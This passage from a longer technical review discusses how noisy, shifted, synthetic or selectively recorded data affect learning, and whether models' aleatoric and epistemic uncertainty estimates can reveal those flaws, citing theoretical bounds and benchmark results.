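Another standard bound appears less sensitive to noise. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) uses it as a starting point. It covers bounded noise, where the flip rate can vary from case to case but never exceeds h. The number of records sufficient for learning then grows with d/(ε(1 − 2h)), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. With 20% flips, the noise factor is 1.7 instead of 2.8.

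The two factors differ because ε means different things. Angluin and Laird measured a rule's error against the correct labels, while Hanashiro et al. measure its excess over the best rule's error on the noisy labels. When h is 20%, a rule with 10% true error has an excess of only 6 points. In general, a learner who wants a true error of ε needs an excess of at most (1 − 2h)ε. Substituting this for ε restores the factor 1/(1 − 2h)².

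The right factor depends on what the labels record. If they are copies of a diagnosis that contain errors, an investigator cares about the correct labels, so the harsher factor applies. If they record whether a patient relapsed, and relapse is partly random, the "noisy" labels are the real outcomes, so the milder factor applies.

The flip rate h can sometimes be estimated from the data. Since a perfect rule disagrees with a share h of the labels, the smallest disagreement of any rule on the list, measured on a large enough sample, estimates h. Diochnos gives a procedure that tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits for h until the best rule's disagreement falls safely below one of them. This works only if a perfect rule is on the list. Without that assumption, a disagreement of 20% could come from flipped labels or from the rule's own errors.

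Noise increases the number of records needed even more when a learner has to serve several groups, which is the case that Hanashiro and his co-authors' own results cover. They suppose that k groups share the same best rule. With clean labels, each extra group adds about 1/ε records. With a constant flip rate such as 25%, it adds about 1/ε² records, or d/ε if learning that group separately takes fewer. Ignoring constants, for an ε of 1% this is up to 10,000 records per group instead of 100. The learner has to check that the shared rule works in each group. With clean labels, a few mistakes would expose a bad rule, but with noisy labels the learner must distinguish 25% disagreement from 26%. The number of noisy records needed to replace one clean record therefore grows as the required accuracy increases.

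### Records from a shifted source

Suppose now that the labels are correct but the records come from a different population. Learning theorists call that population the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure how well it can stand in for the target with a number called the transfer exponent, ρ. It is the smallest number for which, with some constant C, every rule in the family satisfies:

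C × (excess error in the source) ≥ (excess error in the target)^ρ

Suppose everyone whose blood test reading is above some unknown cut-off is ill. In the target population, readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is 0.5. If the source readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2, half of the source records lie above 1 and don't help locate the cut-off. The exponent is 1 and C is 2, so each source record is worth half a target record, whatever the sample size.

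Now suppose that the source has fewer and fewer people as we approach the cut-off from above. Placing the cut-off too high by t then misclassifies a share of the target proportional to t but a share of the source proportional to t². The exponent is 2, and small mistakes rarely show up in source records. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source records are worth about 100 target records, and a million are worth about 1,000. The number of source records needed to match one target record therefore rises from about 100 to about 1,000 as the source grows.

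The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. In this example, it is 1 when moving from the target population to the source. The exponent can also be below 1 if the source has unusually many people close to the cut-off, in which case source records are worth more than target records. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that a learner with both kinds of records can do no better, apart from a constant factor, than one that ignores the less informative set. If 10,000 source records are worth 100 target records, adding them to 100 actual target records won't change the order of magnitude of the error. The learner usually doesn't know which set to ignore, but they show that it can reach the best rate without knowing ρ by choosing the rule with the lowest target error among those with low source error.

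All this assumes that the same rule is best in both populations. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, drop that assumption. They study a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on a weighted mixture of target and source records. They define the effective sample size as 1 divided by the largest weight on any record, when the weights add up to 1. This is never larger than Kish's effective sample size.

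In one of their examples, the learner has 50 target records and 1,000 source records. For every kind of case, the source favours the opposite label from the target, but only half as strongly. For instance, patients with a 60% chance of illness in the target have a 45% chance in the source. The table shows what happens as the source gets more of the total weight.

| Share of weight on the source | Effective sample size | Chance of illness in the mixture | Target error per unit of mixture error, at most |
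|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60% | 1 |
| One third | 75 | 55% | 2 |
| One half | 100 | 52.5% | 4 |
| Every record equal (95%) | 1,050 | 45.7% | No limit: the mixture favours the wrong label |

Raising the weight from one third to one half increases the effective size from 75 to 100, and every patient keeps the right label. But the constant that limits how often near-ties occur doubles from 8 to 16, so the mixture is harder to learn. An error in learning it can also lead to twice as much error in the target. The heavier weight gives the better guarantee only if it halves the bound on the mixture error, which a one-third increase in effective size is unlikely to do. Weighting every record equally gives the largest effective size, but every patient then gets the wrong label.

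Chen and Feng also study a source whose labels are systematically reversed. A learner who flips the labels back gets an accurate classifier, as with labels that are wrong nine times out of ten. If the target sample is at most half the size of the source, a learner who keeps the labels and only adjusts the weights has an exponentially larger worst-case error, even if they know the labels are reversed.

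### Measured exchange rates

Few of these formulas apply directly to large neural networks, so some researchers have measured exchange rates by experiment. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, trained more than 80 diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. They added random noise to some of the training images and used those images only to train the models to remove noise beyond the level already present. For lower noise levels, they trained the models only on clean images.

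The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at the heaviest noise level in the main experiments. The score is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better.

| Clean share of the full data set | Clean images only | Clean images plus noisy remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.99 | – |
| 90% | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 70% | 2.20 | 2.14 |
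| 50% | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| 30% | 3.99 | 2.42 |
| 10% | 17.30 | 2.81 |
| 0% | – | 60.73 |

Daras and his co-authors estimate how many noisy images one clean image is worth by comparing the two columns. If a smaller set of clean images beats a mixture, the noisy images in the mixture can't be worth more than the extra clean images in the smaller set. They conclude that one clean image is worth 1.5 to 1.75 noisy ones at this noise level, on all three data sets. The scores for two of the data sets fit this range, but the CIFAR-10 scores imply that noisy images are worth less. There, 10% clean images plus 90% noisy ones scored 2.81, which is worse than 50% clean images alone and better than 30%. The noisy images were therefore worth as much as clean images making up 20% to 40% of the data set, or one clean image for every 2.25 to 4.5 noisy ones.

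They claim that a poor image counts as a fixed fraction of a clean one only when at least 10% of the images are clean. Without any clean images, the score (lower is better) was 60.73, or 11.93 with a slower training method. Replacing 1% of the images with clean ones brought it down to 3.53. The first few clean images improve the score far more than later ones.

Their theory, which models data as k clusters blurred by noise, offers a reason. If clean records have a noise level of 1 and poor ones a noise level of σ, a poor record counts as 1/σ⁴ of a clean one for finding the broad structure, but only 1/σ^(4k−2) for locating the clusters precisely. With σ = 2 and three clusters, those fractions are 1/16 and 1/1,024. With photographs, a model can likewise learn shapes from noisy images and texture from a few clean ones. The score is also more sensitive to mistakes in shape than in texture, so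 noisy images would probably count for less under a measure that gave texture more weight.

In cell biology the measurements themselves are often poor, because instruments detect only some of the RNA molecules in each cell. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, fitted 1,670 models to gene-expression, image and protein-sequence data while adding noise step by step. They scored each model by the mutual information between its internal representation of a sample and a fact they had held back, such as the age of the embryo a cell came from. The scores followed a curve:

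I(η) = I_max − ½ log₂[(η/η̄ + 1)/(η/η̄ + 2^(−2 I_max))]

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio, which for gene expression is proportional to the number of molecules detected per cell. I_max is the score with perfect measurements, and η̄ is the signal-to-noise ratio at which better measurement could add at most half a bit. If I_max is 2 bits, the score is 0.62 bits at a tenth of η̄, 1.54 at η̄ and 1.94 at ten times η̄. Gowri and colleagues derived the curve from a simple model of a noisy communication channel. It closely fits very different kinds of data, which is stronger evidence for it than any one experiment. They say they can't yet explain why such a simple model works.

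The curve doesn't show how many extra cells would make up for measuring fewer molecules in each. Gowri and colleagues studied the number of cells separately and found that most models came close to their limit with fewer than 10,000 cells, which is less than the data sets contained. Adding cells would therefore help little, but measuring more molecules per cell would still help on some tasks. How much noise is tolerable also depends on the model. Geneformer, a transformer model, came within half a bit of its limit with fewer than 1,000 molecules per cell on every task. scVI needed about 4,000 on one task but captured more information overall.

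### When more poor data stops helping

An exchange rate stops working if part of the error doesn't shrink as records accumulate. Chen and Feng study a model where the line separating the two labels in the source is tilted away from the target's line by up to τ. If s is the strength of the useful signal in the source, then by their formula m source records are worth about s²/(1/m + τ²) target records. With s at 1 and τ at 0.1, 100 source records are worth about 50 target records, 1,000 about 91 and a million about 100. More source records shrink the 1/m term but not τ², because someone who knew the source completely still wouldn't know how it differs from the target.

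Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find a similar limit for synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse*, where they define synthetic data as training data from any distribution that differs from the real one. In linear regression, if a fraction *p* of a large training set is synthetic, the fitted model ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the real relationship to the synthetic one. The error therefore levels off at *p*² times the squared distance between the two relationships. They conclude that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping, and that reweighting can't fix this unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They report supporting experiments with GPT-2 language models and image networks.

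How much the limit matters depends on the size of the data set. Suppose the true disease rate is 30% and the synthetic records show 40%. If 1% of the records are synthetic, the average rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, which caps the effective sample size at 210,000. A hospital with 5,000 records would not notice, but a company training on billions of records might. If 10% are synthetic, the cap is 2,100.

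Deliberate corruption can be worse than random errors. Diochnos recounts a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in which an adversary can replace a share h of the records with any case and label. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about one rare type of patient, who makes up a share ε of the population. The adversary submits only patients of this type, with the wrong label. Once h reaches ε/(1 + ε), the type appears equally often with both labels, and the records look the same whichever rule is right. If the adversary corrupts about 9.1% of the records, no learner can guarantee an error below 10%, however many records it has. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels would only increase the number of records needed.

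Poor records can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse regressions with more features than records. Their method fits the source data exactly, then changes that fit as little as possible to match the target data exactly. They prove that using the source data always adds variance, so it helps only if it reduces the bias by more than it increases the variance.

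Their formulas for independent, equally variable features show when source records help and when they hurt. With 1,000 features, 100 target records and a signal (the squared length of the true coefficients) ten times the noise variance, using the target records alone gives an error of 9.1, in units of the noise variance. Adding 500 source records with exactly the same relationship lowers the error to 5.5. If the squared difference between the source and target coefficients is half the size of the signal, the error is 7.8. If it is as large as the signal, the error is 10.0, which is worse than using the target records alone. Too many source records can hurt even when the relationship is identical. With 900 of them the error is 9.2, because a model that fits almost as many records as it has features magnifies the noise in them.

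## Evidence from varying data quantity and label noise separately

The learning theorists' discounts apply when someone already knows how the data are flawed. People who separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty hope to learn this from the model itself. A high epistemic estimate should mean too few records, and a high aleatoric estimate should mean noisy records. Researchers can test this by removing records without changing the labels, or corrupting labels without changing the number of records, and checking which estimate changes.

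### Two estimates that rise and fall together

The debate intensified when Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) published *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on two collections of labelled photographs, the large ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by aleatoric and by epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the order is identical, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

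Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, so a model has seen fewer like them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among people who had labelled the same image as a measure of its true ambiguity. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the decomposition formulas were at fault, not the images. However, nobody has a direct measurement of true epistemic uncertainty, so the comparison still relied on the models' own estimates of it.

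They also found that two of the estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. One is the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The other, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The Mahalanobis method was the best of all the estimates at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement. But its developers' procedure includes training on examples of corrupted images, and the method was no longer the best when the test images were more heavily corrupted than those examples.

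### Changing one cause at a time

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) retrained models under controlled changes, because a correlation across images can't show what makes each estimate change. In one experiment they used 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. In the other they kept all the data and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, in steps of 10 percentage points.

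Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be tested for consistency and orthogonality. An estimate is consistent if it rises with its own kind of true uncertainty, and orthogonal if it does not change with the other kind, except where the two true uncertainties are correlated. Consistency alone is a weak test because total uncertainty falls as data accumulate and rises with label noise, so a method that used it for both estimates would look consistent without separating the two kinds.

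True uncertainty can't be observed, so de Jong and colleagues use the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a proxy. They combine four correlations into a disentanglement error, which is the average distance of each from its ideal value of 1 for the two consistency correlations and 0 for the two orthogonality ones. An estimator that gives total uncertainty for both estimates would score 0.5, because two correlations would be ideal and two would be off by 1. Two estimates made of random noise would also score about 0.5.

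They tried four approximations to a Bayesian network. The first two were dropout, with 50 runs per prediction, and an ensemble of ten networks. The third, DropConnect, switches off individual connections instead of whole units, and the fourth, Flipout, draws the weights of the last layers from learned distributions. The four data sets contained photographs, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings of people imagining movements. The table gives results for the entropy split, averaged over the data sets. The two leakage columns average the absolute values of the correlations.

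| Method | Epistemic estimate and data quantity (ideal 1) | Aleatoric estimate and data quantity (ideal 0) | Aleatoric estimate and label noise (ideal 1) | Epistemic estimate and label noise (ideal 0) | Disentanglement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.363 |
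| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.434 |

Most of the estimates respond to the cause they are meant to track, but all of them also respond to the other one. The average errors are slightly below 0.5. De Jong and colleagues name the ensemble as the best method, but Flipout does better on their averages. Flipout's result isn't stable, though, since the correlation between its aleatoric estimate and data quantity was 0.13 on the photographs and −0.95 on the clothing.

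They also tested a split in the style of Kendall and Gal, in which the network predicts a variance for its raw scores before these become probabilities. It did worse with all four methods, and its average errors ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. As label noise increased, its epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose almost together, with average correlations above 0.9.

### Why the aleatoric estimate moves with the amount of data

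For most models in these experiments, the aleatoric estimate rose as data were added. A likely reason is that a network trained for a long time on a few images can fit them exactly and become overconfident on new images. Each member of an ensemble does this, so the average entropy is low. Alamri and colleagues saw the same pattern in the simulation where a network's uncertainty rose towards its true level as the data grew.

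Mucsányi and colleagues ran a similar check on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found the opposite result. For most methods, both estimates fell as the training set grew. In their five-network ensemble, going from 10% to 100% of the data lowered the epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037. It also lowered the aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to be irreducible, from 0.235 to 0.084, a drop of 64%.

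The length of training may explain the conflict. De Jong and colleagues gave small training sets more passes through the data, so that every model made about the same number of updates. When they instead fixed the number of passes in a toy problem, the models trained on little data underfitted, drawing too simple a boundary, and gave higher aleatoric estimates. A shortage of records can therefore raise or lower the aleatoric estimate, depending on the training schedule, so a high estimate for a group doesn't by itself show that the group's labels are noisy.

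The reverse effect, of label noise on the epistemic estimate, is harder to judge. Noisy labels carry less information, so an accurate epistemic estimate should rise when labels are shuffled. With a known flip rate of 20%, for example, 1,000 labels give only about as much information as 320 clean ones for estimating a disease rate of 30%. The experiment instead assumes that shuffling labels leaves true epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged except in extreme cases.

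A correlation also ignores the size of a change. For example, the simple Beta posterior for the disease rate after 1,000 records, with the flipped labels treated as accurate, has an epistemic variance of 0.00021 without flips and 0.00025 when half the labels are flipped, a rise of less than a fifth. Yet across flip rates from 0% to 50% in steps of 10%, the correlation between that variance and the flip rate is 0.96. In the disentanglement error this would count as almost total leakage, even though the posterior is exact. An aleatoric estimate that changes with the number of records can't be justified in the same way, because the true randomness of an outcome doesn't depend on how many records someone has collected.

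### The result on ImageNet

De Jong and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet from random starting weights. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of about 0.97 with data quantity and 0.015 with label noise, the best separation they report for an epistemic estimate. Two other measures of disagreement between the networks had correlations of 0.64 and 0.69 with label noise at the same settings. The aleatoric estimate tracked label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with data quantity was also 0.95 in absolute value.

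Retraining on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so each correlation comes from a single run at four settings. The data sets ranged from 25% to 100% of the images, and the noise from 0% to 75% of the labels. With four points, an estimate that rose at first and then fell back would score about the same as one that never moved. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate did fall when every label was shuffled. Four settings there gave an overall error within 0.05 of the figure from ten settings, which gives more confidence in the overall error than in any one correlation. The smallest ImageNet training set was a quarter of the full data, or several hundred thousand images, so the result is weak evidence about groups with a few hundred records.

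### Whether correlated estimates prove failure

De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation between the two estimates as evidence. They prove that if the two true uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too, assuming each estimate is a multiple of its true value plus an error. Ambiguous images in ImageNet are also unfamiliar, so on this argument a high correlation could be a sign of a good model.

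The proof is correct, and it means that a correlation above zero isn't a failure. But the same assumptions, with independent errors, also limit how high the correlation can be. If the aleatoric estimate depends only on true aleatoric uncertainty plus independent error, then:

correlation of the two estimates = (aleatoric estimate with true aleatoric) × (true aleatoric with epistemic estimate)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so the correlation between the estimates can't exceed the second factor. Mucsányi and colleagues measured that factor, using human disagreement as the true value, and got at most 0.45 on ImageNet. Accurate estimates should therefore have had a correlation of at most 0.45, but the lowest correlation the researchers found was 0.78.

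A defender could answer that human disagreement is a poor measure of true ambiguity, because every annotator agreed on many images and the exact amount of disagreement on the rest is noisy. This would lower the measured correlation. But reconciling 0.45 with 0.78 would require human disagreement to correlate at no more than 0.58 with true ambiguity. On CIFAR-10, where the figures are 0.39 and 0.93, the limit would be 0.42. (The product rule is exact for linear correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.) Correlations this low are possible, but that is a lot to assume, and if it were true, nobody would have a usable measure of aleatoric uncertainty for images.

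The two groups also measured different things. Mucsányi and colleagues compared images within one data set, whereas de Jong and colleagues compared averages over whole data sets. The latter accept that good separation of averages doesn't guarantee good separation for an individual image, which is needed to decide whether to pass a single case to a doctor. Both groups nevertheless found that the aleatoric estimate fails.

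### Per-class contributions and the effect of pretraining

*Not Just How Much, But Where* adds a label-noise test that measures the size of the leak. Its main purpose is to divide the epistemic part of the entropy split among the classes. The division comes from approximating entropy by a quadratic curve around the mean prediction. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so averaging over the model's predictions gives:

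mutual information ≈ sum over classes of (variance of the class's probability) / (2 × its mean)

Each term is that class's contribution. Suppose a model's predictions give a serious disease a probability of 2% half the time and 10% the other half, for a mean of 6%. The variance is 0.0016 and the contribution is 0.0133. If the probability of a common condition varies by the same amount around a mean of 56%, the variance is the same but the contribution is only 0.0014.

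One experiment tested this on photographs of the retina, where missing serious damage from diabetes is much worse than a false alarm. The system kept the 80% of photographs it was least uncertain about and referred the rest. When it ranked photographs by the larger of the two serious grades' contributions to the uncertainty, it wrongly classified as safe 30.2% of the serious cases it kept, compared with 33.9% when it used mutual information. This advantage disappeared with dropout, because the quadratic approximation is poor when a few predictions lie far from the mean.

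For the label-noise test, they replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random in Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They divided the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, so a ratio of 0 means that the epistemic estimate did not rise, and a ratio of 1 means that both rose by the same percentage. With their main model, a Bayesian network that describes the uncertainty in all its weights with relatively few parameters, every ratio was below 0.05, both for mutual information and for the sum of the contributions. Two other kinds of network, trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, had somewhat higher ratios, averaging 0.06 to 0.11. When they froze a network already trained on other images and added a small Bayesian layer on top, the ratios on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.74 to 1.97.

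De Jong and colleagues found much the same with ensembles. Three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights had a disentanglement error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Both leakage correlations were above 0.9. The fine-tuned networks' epistemic estimates were also very small, presumably because networks with a common starting point disagree little. This matters because most people who build a medical classifier start from a pretrained network.

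Both papers suggest that pretraining may account for some of the earlier bad results, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because they trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and most of those had even higher correlations. The label-noise test in *Not Just How Much, But Where* checks only whether noise affects the epistemic estimate. It doesn't check whether data quantity affects the aleatoric estimate, which de Jong and colleagues found to be the larger effect.

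### Epistemic collapse

The epistemic estimate can also shrink for reasons unrelated to data. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier accounts of this effect, known as epistemic collapse. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) described an "epistemic uncertainty hole", in which the estimate becomes small as models grow, even with limited training data. Kirsch (2025) proposed that this happens because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each large network were the average of ten independent small ones, the variance between large networks would be a tenth of the variance between small ones. An ensemble of large networks would then have a low epistemic estimate, because averaging within each network would hide the disagreement between the small ones.

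Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on the same images, so the amount of data stayed constant. The epistemic share of total entropy fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest.

They also found a cause in how the entropy split is calculated. If an ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty is exactly zero, every member must be certain of some class. With five members and two classes, the vote can then only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic part can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Values in between require at least one member to be unsure, which adds to the aleatoric part.

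For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that the lowest aleatoric uncertainty for a given total uncertainty always comes from an ensemble with at most one unsure member. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the N members, so in this case it is the unsure member's entropy divided by N. Two-class entropy is at most log 2, so this minimum is at most log(2)/N. All impossible pairs of total and aleatoric uncertainty therefore have aleatoric uncertainty below log(2)/N, which is 0.2 bits for five members. Their simulations support the same boundary for more than two classes, but they have not proved it.

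The proof lets us calculate the largest epistemic share that an ensemble of N members can produce. If the members' average probability for the less likely class is p, and p is below 1/N, the share is largest when one member gives that class a probability of N × p and all the others give it zero.

| Average probability of the less likely class | Highest epistemic share, 5 members | 10 members | 50 members |
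|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 34% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 22% | 32% | 55% |
| 0.02% | 17% | 24% | 41% |

When an ensemble of five models gives a patient a 0.2% chance of illness, at most 22% of its uncertainty can be epistemic, whatever data it was trained on. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the lower rows of the table. Adding members to the ensemble raises the limit, and in the experiments it also raised the epistemic share. Part of that rise has a separate cause, which is that a small sample of predictions underestimates their spread. Christensen and colleagues correct for this.

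They don't claim that the boundary is the only cause of collapse, and it can't explain most of the correlations that started the debate. Several methods in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues drew 1,000 predictions per image, for which the impossible region ends at 0.001 bits, and their estimates were still highly correlated. The boundary does affect comparisons of epistemic shares between models of different sizes, or between a group with predictions near 50% and one with predictions near zero.

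### A group with more records and more epistemic uncertainty

Many people would like to use the variance split to compare groups. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose calling a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same for each demographic group. They split the variance of a Bayesian neural network's predictions for each person and average each part over the group. Using artificial data, they show that a model can be fair by the usual measures, such as equal error rates, and unfair by theirs, or the reverse. They also argue that the gaps between groups can show whether one group has too little data or noisy data.

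COMPAS, a criminal-justice data set that fairness researchers often use, is an obvious place to try this. Epistemic uncertainty is usually expected to be higher for the group with fewer records. If an investigator found that it was higher for the group with more records, this would not show that the group needs still more, since at least three other explanations would fit.

The groups may have different rates of reoffending. With a Beta posterior, 2,000 records from a group with a 50% rate leave an epistemic variance of about 0.000125, while 1,000 records from a group with a 10% rate leave about 0.000090. The larger group has 38% more epistemic variance despite having twice the data, because a rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely. Dividing by total variance removes this effect, and the larger group then has half the epistemic share of the smaller one. Which group appears to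 have more epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on whether the investigator reports the variance or the share.

The larger group may also be more varied. If its 2,000 records are spread over 40 combinations of age, charge and criminal history, each combination has 50 records, compared with 100 in a smaller group with 1,000 records and 10 combinations. At the same 30% rate, the average epistemic variance in the larger group is about twice as high. More records would help here, but only for the sparse combinations, and the group's total doesn't show which those are.

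Alternatively, officials may record reoffending less accurately for the larger group. The experiments with shuffled labels suggest that some of this noise would then appear as epistemic uncertainty, and collecting more records of the same kind would be the wrong remedy.

Kuzucu and colleagues compare groups within one trained model, so they see only the combined effect of all these causes. Following the controlled experiments, the investigator could retrain the model on a random half of the larger group's records. If the number of records is what limits the estimate, the group's epistemic variance should roughly double. If it hardly changes, she should look at the model and the labels before paying for more records.

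## Whether a model's uncertainty can reveal unrepresentative data

The controlled experiments varied the number of records given to a model and the accuracy of the labels, but not which people the records covered. A change in who is included is harder to detect from an uncertainty estimate, as an example with two populations shows.

An investigator studies two populations of 10,000 people. From each population, she has 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question, and 600 of them said yes. Of the 9,000 people she did not reach, 60% would say yes in the first population and 40% in the second.

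| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Yes among the 1,000 recorded | 60% | 60% |
| Yes among the other 9,000 | 60% | 40% |
| True rate | 60% | 42% |
| Standard error she reports (points) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual error (points) | 0 | 18 |

In the second population, the variance of the answers (0.42 × 0.58) divided by the squared error (0.18²) is 7.5, and Meng's formula gives the same figure. Her 1,000 records are therefore equivalent to a random sample of seven or eight people. In the first population, they are equivalent to a random sample of about 1,000 people if she chose them at random.

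The standard error, a Bayesian posterior and the disagreement within an ensemble are all functions of the sample. Because the two samples are identical, each of these measures gives the same result for both and can't be right about both. Recording more about each person doesn't remove the problem, because the people she missed could still answer differently from recorded people of the same age and postcode. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) makes the general point that even someone who could sample forever would recover only the distribution of the observed data. It calls two complete populations "observationally equivalent" if they imply the same observed data.

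The sample does limit what the true rate can be. If none of the 9,000 people she didn't reach would say yes, the true rate is 6%, and if all of them would, it is 96%. The 90-point gap equals their share of the population. To narrow it, she has to assume something about those people or find out more about them.

### Assumptions the sample cannot check

If the investigator assumes that she drew the 1,000 people at random, the standard error of 1.5 points is correct. If she assumes that recorded and unrecorded people with the same characteristics answer alike on average, she can reweight the sample, provided she knows the characteristics of the whole population. The answers she has can't confirm either assumption. Geert Molenberghs and colleagues showed in 2008 that every model in which missingness depends on the missing values has a counterpart in which it doesn't, and that both fit the observed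 data equally well. Hennig (2021) connects problems of this kind to that result in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*.

Hennig's main example is records that share an error. Suppose an investigator takes a normally distributed measurement from patients at a single clinic, and any two patients' values have the same correlation r. The effective sample size for the average can't exceed 1/r, which is 20 if r is 0.05, however many patients she measures. She could estimate r from the differences between clinics if she had 50 of them, but Hennig proves that with only one, no test on the data can distinguish one value of r from another. Whatever the patients share moves all their values together, and the remaining scatter looks exactly like independent data.

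Stronger assumptions can make the true rate recoverable, but the answer then depends on those assumptions. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) studies models in which the chance that a value is missing follows an assumed curve as the value rises. Two popular choices, the logistic and probit curves, have nearly the same S shape. Fewer models are identifiable with the logistic curve than with the probit, so whether an analyst can recover the true rate may depend on a choice between curves that the data can hardly distinguish.

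*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) is more optimistic. In its method, analysts draw a diagram of what they think causes values to be missing. They can then use the diagram to work out which quantities are recoverable, sometimes even when missingness depends on the missing values. They can also test some diagrams against the observed data and reject any that the data contradict.

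Knowing how a study enrolled people can serve the same purpose. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) considers studies that enrolled only infected people or could observe only survivors. It simulates the population and the selection together, then trains a neural network to infer the population's parameters from the biased records. The analyst has to know the study's design to simulate the selection.

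### Unfamiliar inputs

Selective recording can sometimes be detected. If a hospital's records include nobody over 80, a program can calculate that an 85-year-old patient is far from all its training data. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use the term "distributional uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from a mismatch between training and test data. Bayesian methods usually count it as part of epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales treat it separately because it has a particular remedy, collecting training data from the unfamiliar region.

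Their Prior Network is an early relative of the evidential networks and also outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. For a clear case, the distribution should concentrate near certainty in one class. For a familiar but ambiguous case, it should concentrate on equal probabilities for all the classes. For an unfamiliar case, it should be flat, so that every set of probabilities is equally plausible. The developers train the network on ordinary examples with a concentrated target and on unfamiliar examples with a flat one. They don't have real examples of everything the network might meet later, so they generate artificial unfamiliar examples or use another data set.

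In one test, Malinin and Gales asked whether a network trained on handwritten digits could tell them from characters in other alphabets. They scored each measure of uncertainty by how often it was higher for one of those characters than for a digit.

| Measure of uncertainty | Clean images | Very noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network's prediction | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Mutual information, with dropout | 99.3% | 79.1% |
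| Spread of the Prior Network's Dirichlet | 100% | 99.8% |

Entropy fails on the noisy images because the digits are now hard to read too, so the network's predictions are uncertain for all the images. The Prior Network separates noise from unfamiliarity almost perfectly, but it had the advantage of a second training set of unfamiliar images.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, simulate possible shifts without a second data set, using the chance differences between many small samples drawn from the training data. Their prior depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, so uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data.

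These methods detect gaps in the inputs. They would find none in data set C, because only the disease affected who was included, and C still contains plenty of people like each new patient.

### Selection on the outcome

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated this harder kind of selection. Each case had one input and a numerical outcome with random noise. A case's chance of entering the training data fell as the input rose, and also depended on a hidden factor that was correlated with the noise. A bank has similar data when it sees repayments only on the loans it granted, and its loan officers used information about applicants that was never recorded.

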